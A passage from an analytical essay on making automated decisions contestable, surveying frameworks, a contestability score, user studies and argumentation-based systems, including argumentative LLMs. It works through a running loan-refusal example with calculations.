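Kars Alfrink and colleagues combined many of these proposals in one framework. It consists of five system features and six development practices drawn from a literature review, as Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, report. The features are:

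- built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour, such as a second, external system that checks decisions;
- interactive control over decisions, such as a way to correct one or add context to it;
- explanations of the system's behaviour, including why the operator thinks a decision is justified;
- human review and a way to request intervention;
- tools that let decision subjects and third parties scrutinise the system as a whole.

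The practices concern how organisations develop and run the system:

- safeguards before development begins, such as impact assessments;
- "agonistic" development, in which groups with conflicting interests argue over design choices;
- quality assurance during development;
- quality assurance after deployment;
- risk mitigation, such as teaching users about the system's limits;
- oversight by third parties.

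The framework therefore treats review, interaction and participation in design as complementary. This seems right, because each catches problems that the others miss. A group of borrowers could persuade a bank to drop its rule on career breaks before the rule harmed anyone, but they could not foresee every unusual employment history, so individual applicants would still need a way to object. A consultation also gives people little power if the bank can ignore it, whereas an appeal at least requires the bank to give an answer about a particular case.

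Whether the framework works in practice is less certain. *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that researchers have evaluated little of this design knowledge with practitioners. Yurrita and colleagues object that both the framework and the account by Lyons and colleagues rest on theoretical claims and give little insight into which elements decision subjects need.

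### A score for contestability

In *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) try to measure contestability with a Contestability Assessment Score, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers eight properties. An assessor fills in a questionnaire, divides the points for each property by the maximum available, multiplies the result by that property's weight and adds up the weighted results. Explainability has by far the largest weight because the researchers regard other properties as dependent on it.

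They applied the score to three example systems, which help read chest X-rays, approve personal loans and recommend news. The loan system is an unnamed major bank's black-box model. It gives applicants brief reasons such as "insufficient credit history", and lets them appeal online, in English only, to a separate internal team that often takes more than 30 days. The loan system's points and the resulting contributions are as follows.

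| Property | Weight | Points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
| Traceability, or how well the system logs its decisions | 0.12 | 7 of 10 | 0.084 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
| Adaptivity, or whether feedback leads to corrections | 0.10 | 0 of 2 | 0.000 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
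| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 3 of 10 | 0.021 |
| Quality of explanations, as rated by users | 0.07 | 20 of 50 | 0.028 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.513 |

Moreira and colleagues give the bank a total of 0.44, but the contributions add up to 0.513. Their totals for the bank after two rounds of improvements, 0.62 and 0.85, should be 0.801 and 0.960. The news system's total should be 0.376, not 0.32, while the X-ray system's 0.551 is correct. Correcting the errors doesn't change the order of the three systems, but the printed totals make the bank look considerably worse than the correct ones do.

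The scoring also involves a lot of judgment. Moreira and colleagues chose the weights and assigned the points themselves, and they acknowledge that the assessments are subjective. They call the bank's safeguards "minimal" and note that it does not promise people who appeal any protection from retaliation. The bank still gets full marks for safeguards because the only options are "none" and "present".

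A more basic weakness is that strength in one property can make up for the absence of another. Openness and ease of contestation together account for only 0.19 of the total. A system that let nobody contest anything could therefore score up to 0.81, provided it was transparent, well logged and audited, and its developers learned from other feedback. The ability to correct a particular decision, which is the first level of adaptivity, adds just 0.05. Moreira and colleagues include the success rate of contestations in their formal definition of contestability, but not among the eight properties in the score.

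If the bank replaced its black-box model with an argument graph that applicants could understand, its explainability score would rise from 1 point to 2 and its total from 0.513 to 0.663. No other single step on the questionnaire adds more. But the bank could make this change and go on rejecting every appeal, so the score is better for finding missing parts of a process than for judging whether the process works.

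### What people do and what they ask for

A right of appeal helps only people who use it. Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about content moderation, in which platforms remove posts or suspend accounts, partly by automated means. Lyons and colleagues report that 230 of them had appealed. Many of those who appealed had trouble, because some platforms gave no instructions and some users never received a reply or a resolution. Another 245 chose not to appeal, according to *Designing for Contestation*, and some said they did not know how or did not expect an answer.

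If a bank wrongly refused 20 applicants and they appealed about as often as the people in this survey, roughly nine would appeal. Even a reviewer who never made a mistake would leave the other 11 refusals in place. Borrowers may behave differently from social media users, but the example shows why a bank cannot infer from a low number of appeals that it makes few errors.

Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 potential decision subjects about a system that the city of Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. The participants had experience of renting out their homes and differed in how much they knew about AI. After someone reported an address, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) would estimate the probability that the owner was renting it out illegally. The city had not deployed the system, so the researchers asked participants to imagine that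 it had flagged them, and then asked what they would want to contest, how they would make their case and what information they would need.

The participants wanted information that would help them understand the decision and do something about it, but they did not want to interpret it alone. They were willing to talk to officials and to outsiders such as legal advisers. They also asked for help with their challenge from the city and from other people in the same position, and they wanted to know who was responsible for what inside the organisation. Yurrita and colleagues conclude that contestability goes beyond individual appeals and requires cooperation between officials, citizens and third parties.

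This conclusion is a problem for any proposal that gives decision subjects only an argument graph and a way to edit it. The loan applicant might need someone to explain what a base score is, and might want to compare her case with those of other applicants before choosing an objection. The interviews don't show how well she would manage, because the participants responded to an imagined decision by a random forest and had no graph to work with. They are evidence of what people expect to need, which may differ from what helps them when a real loan is at stake.

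### Feeling fairly treated and getting the right decision

Much of the interest in contestability comes from research on procedural justice, which studies how people's willingness to accept a decision depends on the way an authority reached it. Yurrita and colleagues cite an influential theory that people's behaviour depends strongly on whether they judge the procedure to be fair. Contestation might make a procedure seem fairer by giving people a chance to present their views ("voice") and some influence over the result.

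Citing earlier research, Yurrita and colleagues warn that a process for challenging decisions may fail to make them seem more legitimate, or to give people a greater sense of voice and influence, if it is designed without knowledge of what decision subjects need. They add that people may want to challenge the purpose of a system, or the use of automation at all. Someone with such an objection may not feel heard if she can dispute only the output.

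Even where contestation makes people feel fairly treated, it may not correct errors. A bank could give the loan applicant a clear explanation and a sympathetic hearing and then wrongly confirm the refusal, and she might still feel that the process was fair. Another bank could find its mistake in an internal audit and approve the loan without ever speaking to her, which would correct the error but give her no voice. Operators have some reason to prefer the first result, because people may be more willing to comply with a decision they regard as legitimate. Lyons and colleagues also note that an operator could, in principle, word an explanation to make people less likely to contest the decision.

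To measure whether contestation corrects errors, researchers need cases in which they already know the right decision. Surveys of perceived fairness cannot measure this. Researchers could give people a set of loan refusals, some based on planted mistakes such as a misread payslip, and let them contest the refusals by editing the argument graph. They would then have to count both the wrong refusals that people overturned and the sound ones that people overturned by mistake, since a system that accepted every challenge would reverse every wrong refusal people contested, but also every sound one.

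## Challenging decisions made by explicit rules

An experiment of that kind needs a system whose reasoning people can edit. Leofante and colleagues outlined a plan for one in a position paper presented at a knowledge representation conference in November 2024. They found few computational methods in earlier work on contestability. They divide a contestable system into parts and argue that computational argumentation can supply all of them.

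### The parts of a contestable system

The scheme has two sides, the decision system and the contester, and five parts:

- a decision model, which turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output;
- an explanation method, which gives reasons for one output or describes the model as a whole;
- a redress method, which changes the model when a contestation succeeds;
- a source of grounds, which supplies the contester's reasons for objecting;
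- a means of interaction, through which the two sides exchange explanations and grounds.

The first three belong to the decision system, the fourth belongs to the contester, and both sides need the fifth. The contester can be a person or a program. For instance, a borrower could use her own program to dispute the bank's decisions. Leofante and colleagues did not find this possibility in earlier work.

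Some explanation methods score how much each input contributed to the output, and others trace the steps in between. For a program that sorts texts by topic, a method of the first kind can identify the words that mattered but can't show how the program got from those words to the topic. A model that is already readable, such as a short set of rules, can serve as its own explanation.

Leofante and colleagues want explanations to be faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model really reaches its decisions. If the bank blamed a career break when its model had relied on the applicant's postcode, she would collect evidence on the wrong subject. They also want explanations to be robust, so that two people with similar records do not get drastically different reasons.

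The two sides might interact in ordinary language, perhaps with a language model phrasing the explanations, or in a formal language designed for exchanges between programs. Either way, whoever contests the decision has to give grounds, such as the letter from the applicant's employer, rather than just state that they disagree.

Redress is simplest when the model consists of rules, because someone can rewrite the rule at fault. A model trained on data may need further training. Leofante and colleagues give the example of FIND, a 2020 tool for correcting text classifiers. It shows users a word cloud for each of the model's internal features, lets them switch off features that look biased or irrelevant, and retrains the model to work without them. This is a form of redress, but it suits a developer better than a borrower, who would struggle to connect a word cloud with her refused loan.

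### Three targets in one loan model

The imaginary bank's lending policy comes down to three rules:

1. Someone who has a job and has taken no career breaks is in continuous employment.
2. Someone in continuous employment gets a loan.
3. Someone who is not in continuous employment does not get a loan.

The applicant has a job but has taken a break, so the first rule does not apply to her. Nothing else in the model shows that she is in continuous employment, so her loan is refused under the third rule.

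The three rules lead to a refusal only if the program treats whatever it cannot prove as false, a convention logicians call negation as failure. In classical logic they lead to no decision about her, because the first rule gives one way to be in continuous employment without ruling out others. Leofante and colleagues allow both readings and use the rules informally, but anyone contesting the decision should know which reading the bank has adopted. Under negation as failure, the bank will refuse her if it has lost the record of her job and lend to her if it has lost the record of her career break.

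She or someone else can aim a challenge at any of three targets.

| Target | What the contester objects to | What the contester has to know |
|---|---|---|
| The output | The refusal | The decision; the reasons help but are not essential |
| The reasoning for one case | The first and third rules as the bank applied them to her | The steps that led to the refusal |
| The model as a whole | A rule, whoever it is applied to | How the model treats applicants in general |

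For the third target, Leofante and colleagues choose the second rule. A regulator might object that a steady job doesn't show that someone can afford the repayments. If the regulator won, the bank would lend to fewer people, and the refused applicant would be no better off. She would gain more from challenging the definition of continuous employment in the first rule.

The targets are harder to separate in a dispute than in theory. When the applicant sends evidence about her training, she is contesting the output. But the redress Leofante and colleagues suggest, an exception for training and parental leave, is a change to the first rule. With that exception, she counts as continuously employed and the second rule grants the loan. Her objection to one decision has therefore changed the policy, and later applicants with similar breaks will also be granted loans.

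Leofante and colleagues leave out challenges to the input, which they call trivial because a successful one doesn't require changing the model. Computing the new result is indeed trivial, since the bank only has to correct the wrong figure and run the rules again. But for the person refused, a misread payslip is as serious as a bad rule, so a system built to this scheme would also need a way to correct inputs.

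### The case for argumentation

Leofante and colleagues describe computational argumentation as "ideally and uniquely suited" to cover every part of the scheme, and they support this by citing existing research on each part.

A program can make decisions directly with an argument graph, or it can build a graph that approximates another model, such as a neural network. The graph then provides explanations, for example as a dispute tree, which sets out an argument, the objections to it and the replies to those objections. Researchers have also designed formal dialogues in which the participants try to persuade each other, share information or spot a malicious participant. A person contesting a decision can express their grounds in the same form as the system's reasoning. Rago, Li and Toni give each side its own argument graph, and an explanation is an exchange of arguments that aims to resolve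 the conflict between the two graphs.

Research relevant to redress includes work on what happens when someone adds an argument to a framework, on how to make a framework "forget" an argument, and on enforcement, which looks for changes that would make a chosen argument acceptable. Incomplete frameworks can also represent doubt about whether an argument or attack belongs in the graph.

The main advantage of argumentation in this case is that the bank and the applicant can use the same graph. The bank's explanation that her employment was not continuous is an argument in the graph, so the applicant can attack it directly with her letter. With a list of feature scores, somebody would first have to work out what her letter means for the score on "career breaks".

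The word "uniquely" is harder to defend, because Leofante and colleagues do not test argumentation against any alternative and acknowledge that other techniques could help with parts of the problem. Formal verification, which proves that a program has a given property, could check that a model works correctly, and other logic-based methods could make explanations faithful. Toni, who co-wrote the position paper, made a more modest claim in *Interactive Explanations for Contestable AI* (2024), a talk given a few months before the conference, saying that computational argumentation "can support" the interactive explanations that contestability requires.

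When the graph only approximates the decision model, the applicant can defeat an argument in the graph without changing the neural network behind it. Until someone retrains the network, the bank could show her a corrected graph while the old network kept making its decisions. Research on revising frameworks offers what Leofante and colleagues call a starting point for models that a graph can represent, but it does not carry the revision back into the model.

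Leofante and colleagues acknowledge that they have not built such a system and that their claim still needs evidence from future work. Researchers have solved some of the separate problems, but combining the solutions into a complete contestable system would take considerable engineering. Applying the approach to modern AI would also require programs that can evaluate very large argument graphs. The scheme has only two parties, but a dispute over a loan might involve the customer, the bank and a regulator.

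### A language model that proposes arguments

The position paper leaves open who would write the arguments. People have traditionally written them by hand for one subject at a time, which is slow and expensive. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, propose having a language model write them. Rago and Toni co-wrote both papers, so the second develops the same research programme and is not independent support for it.

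In their design, a language model reads documents and proposes arguments, attacks and supports. A solver, which is a conventional program, then computes the verdict using a fixed evaluation rule, so only the model's proposals can vary from one run to the next. Each argument links to the passage it came from, so a person can check whether the model made it up. When someone adds an argument, inserts an attack or adjusts a strength, the solver recomputes the whole graph's results.

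Vasileiou and colleagues illustrate this with a medical decision. The system recommends a medication because the patient's symptoms match a condition and the medication treats that condition effectively. A physician knows that the patient has a contraindication that makes the medication unsafe for her. The physician adds this as an attack on the argument that the medication is an effective treatment, and the solver may then recommend avoiding the medication and considering an alternative.

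In this example, the contraindication attacks the claim that the medication is effective against the condition. It would make more sense to attack the recommendation, because a contraindication doesn't make the medication less effective. As it stands, the graph rejects a true claim and removes support from any other conclusion that rests on it. The solver cannot detect this because it uses only the links it receives. Users of an editable graph therefore need to be able to put an objection in the right place, which a borrower may find harder than a physician does.

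Vasileiou and colleagues present the design as a vision for future research. They think existing prototypes show it is feasible, but only in constrained settings. Those prototypes tend to generate arguments once, without refining them over several rounds of criticism. Benchmarks mostly test separate tasks, such as extracting arguments from a text, so researchers still need to find out whether people using such a system make fewer errors and can easily find and correct mistakes, and whether inspecting the arguments takes them longer than doing the work themselves. The parties also need rules for who starts a dialogue, how they resolve disagreements and when they stop. A well-written argument may still break the standards of its field.

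### Algocate and the norms behind a decision

Two earlier systems start from rules that people wrote. One is Algocate, which Henin and Daniel Le Métayer developed at Inria, the French computing institute. Henin also studied the algorithm that allocates donor hearts in France. The people affected by its decisions have an obvious interest in more than a technical description.

Henin and Le Métayer distinguish an explanation, which helps people understand a decision, from a justification, which is meant to convince them that the decision is good. In *A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions*, they argue that a justification needs a norm, meaning a standard for good decisions that comes from outside the algorithm, and evidence that the norm applies to the case. The large negative weight that the bank's model gives career breaks explains why the bank refused the applicant, but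 it cannot justify the refusal, because the weight is part of what she is disputing.

A challenge therefore has to do more than point to a feature. In the loan case, the applicant would argue that the bank should have approved the loan because her income covers the repayments and her employer required the break. Algocate is interactive and, according to Freiesleben and colleagues, generates evidence for and against a decision. A norm might be a written rule, an objective such as keeping defaults low, or a set of past decisions that the bank accepts as a reference.

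Norms can conflict, as three invented ones show:

- N1: approve applicants whose income covers the repayments.
- N2: refuse applicants who were not in continuous employment.
- N3: do not count a break for training that the employer required.

N1 supports the applicant and N2 supports the bank. If the bank ranks N2 above N1, the refusal stands despite her income. N3 removes the basis for applying N2 to her. If the bank ranks N3 above N2, only N1 still bears on the result, so the challenge succeeds. Without any ranking, there is no way to choose between the two sides, much as in Dung's example of the Quaker and the Republican.

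Freiesleben and colleagues find the idea of contesting decisions by reference to norms sound, but object that the technical framework is difficult to use in practice because it requires a complete logical specification of the norms for a decision and a ranking of the arguments by strength. In the example above, if the bank left out N3, the applicant's evidence about training would not relate to any specified norm, and the refusal would look justified. Even with N3 included, the system could not use that evidence to reach an answer unless the bank had ranked N3 against N2.

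Ranking also takes more work as the number of norms grows, since forty norms make 780 pairs. Many of those pairs will never conflict, and general principles, such as the lawyers' principle that a specific rule overrides a general one, can settle others. The remaining conflicts require a judgment about policy. For example, a bank and a refused borrower will disagree about how far a good income should make up for an interrupted career, and a ranking settles that question before the borrower can take part.

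Incompleteness is the more serious problem. Banks use machine learning partly because they can't write down every consideration that separates good borrowers from bad ones, and a bank with a complete set of norms could often use those to make its decisions. An incomplete set can still expose a refusal that clearly breaks a written rule. But when the search finds no breach, the reason may just be that the bank never wrote down the norm that would have helped the applicant.

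### Reporting online fraud to the Dutch police

The Dutch National Police use argumentation in a narrower setting, to process citizens' reports of online trade fraud, such as a web shop that takes payment and sends nothing. Not every bad purchase is a crime, since a parcel may be late or the seller may have made an honest mistake. The intake system applies rules to the citizen's answers to decide whether the case is presumably fraud. Leofante and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by AnneMarie Borg and Floris Bex, *Explaining Arguments at the Dutch National Police*, as an example of argumentation that already solves an individual problem.

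The system combines facts and rules into arguments. The rules are defeasible, which means that their conclusions hold unless a better argument defeats them. A much simplified version, invented for illustration, might have four:

1. If the seller used a false name, there was deception.
2. If the web shop was fake, there was deception.
3. If the citizen paid, nothing arrived and there was deception, the case is presumably fraud.
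4. If the seller returned the money, the case is presumably not fraud. (This rule overrides the third.)

Suppose a citizen reports that she paid for headphones that never arrived. The third rule also requires deception, so there is no argument for fraud yet. The system asks more questions because her answers could supply one.

| What the citizen has reported | Current conclusion | Could another answer change it? |
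|---|---|---|
| She paid and nothing arrived | No argument for fraud | Yes, if there was deception |
| She also says the seller used a false name | Presumably fraud | Yes, if the seller returned the money |
| She also says the seller kept the money | Presumably fraud | No |

After the third answer, the system can stop without asking whether the web shop was fake, because the false name has already established deception. If she had begun by saying that the seller had returned her money, the system could have stopped there and reached the opposite conclusion.

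In *Estimating Stability for Efficient Argument-Based Inquiry* (2020), Daphne Odekerken, Borg and Bex call a conclusion stable if no further information that the system could obtain would change its status. Trying every combination of missing answers would test for stability, but 20 unanswered yes-or-no questions have more than a million combinations, so they use a faster method that recognises many, but not all, stable cases. The method never declares an unstable conclusion stable, so the system may ask the citizen an unnecessary question but cannot stop asking too early.

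This guarantee covers only facts that the rules mention. Suppose the seller used his real name and a genuine web shop, but advertised headphones he had never owned. That looks like deception, yet none of the four rules covers it. Once the citizen had answered no to the questions about the name and the shop, the system would reach a stable conclusion that there was no argument for fraud, without asking whether the seller had ever owned the headphones.

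The citizen can correct an answer she got wrong or supply a fact that the system has a question for, and the system can then re-evaluate its conclusion at once. An intake form of this kind gives her no way to add a rule, dispute what counts as deception or argue that a refund should not rule out fraud. To make those objections, she has to reach a person who can change the rules or set them aside. The seller, whom the report accuses, doesn't take part in the intake.

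In terms of the scheme, the police system has a decision model, limited interaction and, in Borg and Bex's work, a method for explaining conclusions. The citizen's grounds are restricted to answers the system can process, and she cannot obtain redress at the level of the rules. However, the system's questions let her influence the conclusion before it is reached, so she has fewer appeals to make afterwards.

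### What rules make easy and what they require

Explicit rules handle exceptions well. A bank that wants to stop counting breaks for required training against applicants can add one exception to its definition of continuous employment and search its records for refusals that the exception would have reversed. Retraining a statistical model on new examples might produce the same result for this applicant but could also change decisions about people with no career breaks.

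Explicit rules also make missing facts easier to handle. Because the rules name the facts they depend on, a program can work out which unknown facts could still change the result and ask about them. If, before applying the third rule, the bank's system had asked the loan applicant why she took her break, she would not have needed to contest the refusal. A system that silently treats unproven facts as false loses this advantage, even if its rules are just as explicit.

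Both advantages depend on someone having turned the policy into rules correctly. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020), which proposes checking opaque systems against formal rules, acknowledges that this is hard when the norms are very complex, for example when applying them takes extensive knowledge of the world or reasoning about causes and consequences. Its approach should therefore work best where regulation is very clear, concerns the system's own behaviour and depends little on the outside world. A rule that a bank must not use an applicant's religion fits this description fairly well. The description does not fit a judgement about whether a career break makes someone less likely to repay a loan, because that depends on the job market, the person's occupation and the reason for the break.

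*Contestable Black Boxes* also requires exhaustive record-keeping, so that people can examine decisions afterwards. The bank would have to keep the facts it used, the rules in force that day and how it ranked them. If it later added the exception for training and kept only the new rules, nobody could tell why it had refused the applicant, or whether it had broken its own policy or followed a bad one.

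Even with good rules and full records, someone has to decide whether a rule's words fit the facts. In the calculations above, an exception for training that the employer required covers the applicant, but in Leofante and colleagues' original example the employer only encouraged the break. A program can apply the exception consistently once someone enters "required" or "not required", but the dispute may be about which to enter. A letter from the employer that strongly recommends a course to anyone hoping for promotion could support either answer. The applicant therefore needs a way to challenge that entry as well as the rule.

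## Challenging a verdict built from a language model's arguments

Rule-based systems need someone to write the rules before the first case arrives. Freedman and colleagues avoid this by having a large language model write new arguments for each case. Their method, called argumentative LLMs or ArgLLMs, checks whether factual claims are true. It has three steps:

1. The model receives a claim with a request for one short argument in favour of it, and then one against. It can decline if it has no convincing argument to offer.
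2. The model receives each argument again and rates, from 0% to 100%, how compelling a case it makes. The rating becomes the argument's base score.
3. A fixed evaluation rule, DF-QuAD in the main experiments, computes the claim's final strength. A strength above 0.5 means "true".

The graph can also have a second layer, in which the model writes a supporting and an attacking argument for each of the two arguments. The claim's base score is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's rating of how likely the claim is to be true.

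One of the test claims was that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The language model Mixtral wrote a supporting argument that his works were once controversial, with a score of 0.85, and an attacking argument about the lack of precise historical records, with a score of 0.70. The claim's final strength was 0.75, so the verdict was "true". With a neutral base score, those two arguments would have given only 0.575. The claim's base score must therefore have been about 0.71, so much of the result came from the model's rating of the claim before either argument was counted.

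A reader can trace the verdict back to these three scores, but the graph doesn't show why an argument deserves 0.85 and not 0.60. The scores also depend on how the researchers phrase the request. In pilot tests, Freedman and colleagues kept the instructions for writing arguments the same and tried three wordings of the request for scores. The average accuracy of the verdicts was 0.591, 0.647 and 0.675 for the three wordings. Someone who disagrees with a score therefore has good reason to challenge it.

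### One contested score

Freedman and colleagues illustrate contestation with an example in which Mixtral's arguments led the system to classify a true claim as false. The attacking argument had a base score of 0.9. When a user notices that its reasoning is fallacious and lowers the score to 0.5, the verdict changes to "true".

The size of the effect depends on the other scores. If the claim starts at 0.5 and has one supporter with a strength of 0.7, the calculation is:

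- before the change, 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.40, so the verdict is "false";
- after the change, 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.60, so the verdict is "true".

With a neutral claim and one argument on each side, any supporting argument stronger than 0.5 and weaker than 0.9 would produce the same reversal. In another of the paper's examples, a user instead adds a supporting argument, which also changes the verdict from "false" to "true".

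A user could also tell an ordinary chatbot that its reasoning is flawed. The chatbot might correct its answer, apologise and repeat the mistake, or give a new answer based on different reasoning. In an ArgLLM, the correction leaves every other argument and score unchanged, and the program only has to repeat the arithmetic.

### Two guarantees about direction

Freedman and colleagues define two properties that an evaluation rule should have if people are to contest verdicts this way. Both depend on whether an argument helps or harms the topic argument, which here is the claim. An argument is "pro" if the path from it to the topic contains an even number of attacks, including zero, and "con" if the number is odd. In the loan graph, "income covers the repayments" is pro because its path has no attacks. "Employment was not continuous" is con because it attacks the topic directly. The rebuttal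 about training is pro because it attacks an attacker.

The graph is Q before a change and Q′ after it. The topic argument is α*, and σ is the final strength that the rule computes.

*Base score contestability* concerns a change to one score. If someone raises the base score of an argument β and changes nothing else, then

- σ in Q of α* ≤ σ in Q′ of α*, if β is pro;
- σ in Q of α* ≥ σ in Q′ of α*, if β is con.

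Raising the score of a pro argument never weakens the claim, and raising the score of a con argument never strengthens it. Lowering a score has the opposite effect, so the user who reduced the con argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5 could be sure that this would not weaken the claim.

*Argument relation contestability* means that the same two inequalities hold when someone adds a new argument β, linked to an existing argument by one attack or support. Removing β reverses the change.

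The proof that DF-QuAD has both properties traces the effect of a change in one argument along the route to the topic. Raising an argument's base score cannot lower its final strength. If an argument gets stronger, whatever it supports gets stronger or stays the same, and whatever it attacks gets weaker or stays the same. Each support on the route therefore preserves the direction of the change, and each attack reverses it. If the number of attacks is even, the topic's strength changes in the original direction or not at all. The same reasoning applies to adding an argument. An argument with strength 0 has no effect under DF-QuAD, so adding one with a score of 0.7 is equivalent to raising its score from 0 to 0.7.

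The inequalities still hold if the topic's strength does not change at all. Freedman and colleagues also define strict versions, which require it to change, and state that Potyka's quadratic energy rule satisfies them. This rule adds up the strengths of the arguments, so any change to one attacker's strength changes the balance between the two sides, and therefore how far the topic's strength moves from its base score.

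The strict versions exclude cases in which the topic's final strength is 1, but they need a further condition. A claim with a base score of 0 and no supporters has a final strength of 0, so a stronger attacker cannot lower it. An argument between the changed argument and the topic can block a change for similar reasons. The strict result for score changes holds if the topic and every argument in between have base scores strictly between 0 and 1.

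Both properties protect the user against a correction that backfires, even if the user is wrong. If the attacking argument had been sound and the user had lowered its score out of stubbornness, the calculation and the verdict would have been the same.

### Changes that leave the verdict alone

A change in the right direction may be too small to change the verdict. If the user had lowered the attacker from 0.9 to only 0.75, the claim would have risen from 0.40 to 0.475 and remained "false".

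The claim's own base score can have the same effect. Suppose the model had given the claim a low base score of 0.2. Lowering the attacker's score from 0.9 to 0.5 would then raise the claim's final score from 0.16 to 0.36, well short of the threshold. To reverse the verdict, the user would also have to dispute the claim's base score or find a much stronger argument.

Under DF-QuAD, a change can also have no effect on the result, as happened with the loan applicant's rebuttal when the bank scored her debts at 1. This can hide the value of a good correction. Suppose a neutral claim has a supporter with a strength of 0.7 and two attackers, X at 1 and Y at 0.9. The correct scores would be 0.3 for X and 0.5 for Y.

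| Correction | Combined attack (DF-QuAD) | Claim under DF-QuAD | Claim under quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.350 | 0.205 |
| Y only | 1.00 | 0.350 | 0.305 |
| X only | 0.93 | 0.385 | 0.400 |
| Both | 0.65 | 0.525 | 0.495 |

Under DF-QuAD, someone who corrects Y first sees no change and might reasonably conclude that Y doesn't matter. But correcting X alone doesn't make the claim true, so Y must be corrected too. Under quadratic energy, each correction changes the claim's score, as the strict properties require, but the score is still just below 0.5 after both. A person could therefore have every correction accepted and still lose because of the operator's choice of rule.

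More generally, DF-QuAD multiplies the effect of a change in one attacker's strength on the combined attack by 1 − v for every other attacker of strength v. If X had a strength of 0.95, lowering Y from 0.9 to 0.5 would raise the claim's strength by only 0.01. The original ArgLLMs mostly avoid this problem because the model writes only one attacker for each argument, but it arises when users add their own attackers and in later systems that generate more of them.

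### Arguments that both help and harm

The two properties assume that the graph is a tree, in which every argument has exactly one route to the topic. In practice, an argument often has more than one. Suppose a borrower changed employers for higher pay and had a gap between the two jobs. The job change supports both "income covers the repayments" and "employment was not continuous". The route through income contains no attacks and the route through employment contains one, so the job change is both pro and con. If both inequalities applied to such an argument, changing its score could never affect the topic, but in fact it can.

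With the original loan scores, adding the job change at 0.5 raises the income argument from 0.6 to 0.8 and the employment objection from 0.8 to 0.9. As a result, "grant the loan" rises from 0.40 to 0.45. If the two original scores are swapped, so that income starts at 0.8 and the objection at 0.6, the same addition lowers "grant the loan" from 0.60 to 0.55. The borrower therefore could not tell from the links alone whether mentioning her new job would help.

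The direction of the effect can even reverse as one score rises. Suppose income starts at 0.5 and the job change supports two separate objections, each starting at 0.2. The strength of "Grant the loan" is 0.57 when the job change scores 0, falls to 0.455 when it scores 0.5, and rises to 0.478 when it scores 0.9. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, find the same problem with changes to edge weights. They prove which way a change in weight moves the topic's strength when there is a single route, but give no guarantee for several routes, because the result depends on the number of routes and the strength of each. They add that many applications use tree-like graphs, where the problem does not arise.

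A program could restore the tree by making one copy of the argument for each route. Each copy would then have a predictable effect. But anyone who thinks the job change deserves a lower score would have to lower both copies, and the combined effect would again be unpredictable.

### Accuracy and later systems

Freedman and colleagues tested accuracy on three sets of 500 claims, with half of each set true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical examination questions. They compared ArgLLMs with direct questioning and with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. These are some of the results for graphs with one layer of arguments.

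| Model and claims | Chain of thought | ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5 | ArgLLM, model scores the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, TruthfulClaim | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MedClaim | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, MedClaim | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform comparably with chain-of-thought prompting. That conclusion is fair for the version in which the model scores the claim, although GPT-3.5-turbo did much worse on medical claims. The version in which the claim starts with a neutral score usually did worse, but its verdicts are easier to contest because they depend only on arguments that the user can read and answer. An operator may have to choose between a more accurate first verdict and one that people can challenge more fully.

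Later systems changed where the arguments and scores come from and how many arguments there are, all of which affects how a user can contest a verdict. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines arguments from three small models and uses a separate model to score them. The scorer chooses from seven labels between "certain" and "uncertain", which the program converts to numbers. A layperson may find it easier to dispute the word "certain" than a score of 0.9. However, three models can produce the same argument in different words. If three copies of an attacking argument each score 0.6, their combined attack is 0.936, and reducing one score to 0.1 lowers this only to 0.856. MArgE can merge arguments with similar meanings, which lets a user answer them once.

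Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, object that ArgLLMs rate each argument separately. In their system, a judge model compares every supporting argument with every attacking argument and picks the more persuasive of each pair. The system converts the results into shares that add up to 1 across all arguments about the same claim, then blends each argument's share with its original rating. Its verdicts were usually more accurate than those of ArgLLMs. With the largest model tested, though, chain-of-thought prompting did better than their system on all three sets of claims.

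The tournament also removes the guarantee of argument relation contestability, under which adding a supporter can't weaken a claim when the other scores stay fixed. Take a neutral claim with one supporter and one attacker, both rated 0.6, and suppose the supporter wins their single comparison. With an equal blend of ratings and shares, the supporter scores 0.8, the attacker 0.3 and the claim 0.75. A user then adds a second supporter, rated 0.3, which also beats the attacker. If the program recalculates the scores, the two supporters split the winners' share, so the first falls to 0.55 and the second scores 0.40. The claim falls to 0.715, even though the user added a winning argument for it.

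*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) introduces inference-time argumentation (ITA), which trains models to write and score arguments instead of relying on prompts alone. ITA also adds a third verdict, "uncertain", for strengths between one third and two thirds. This is a sensible answer when the evidence is mixed, but it makes a full reversal harder. The correction that moved the claim from 0.40 to 0.60 would leave the verdict at "uncertain". To get from "false" to "true", a user has to turn a lead of at least one third for the attackers into a lead of at least one third for the supporters.

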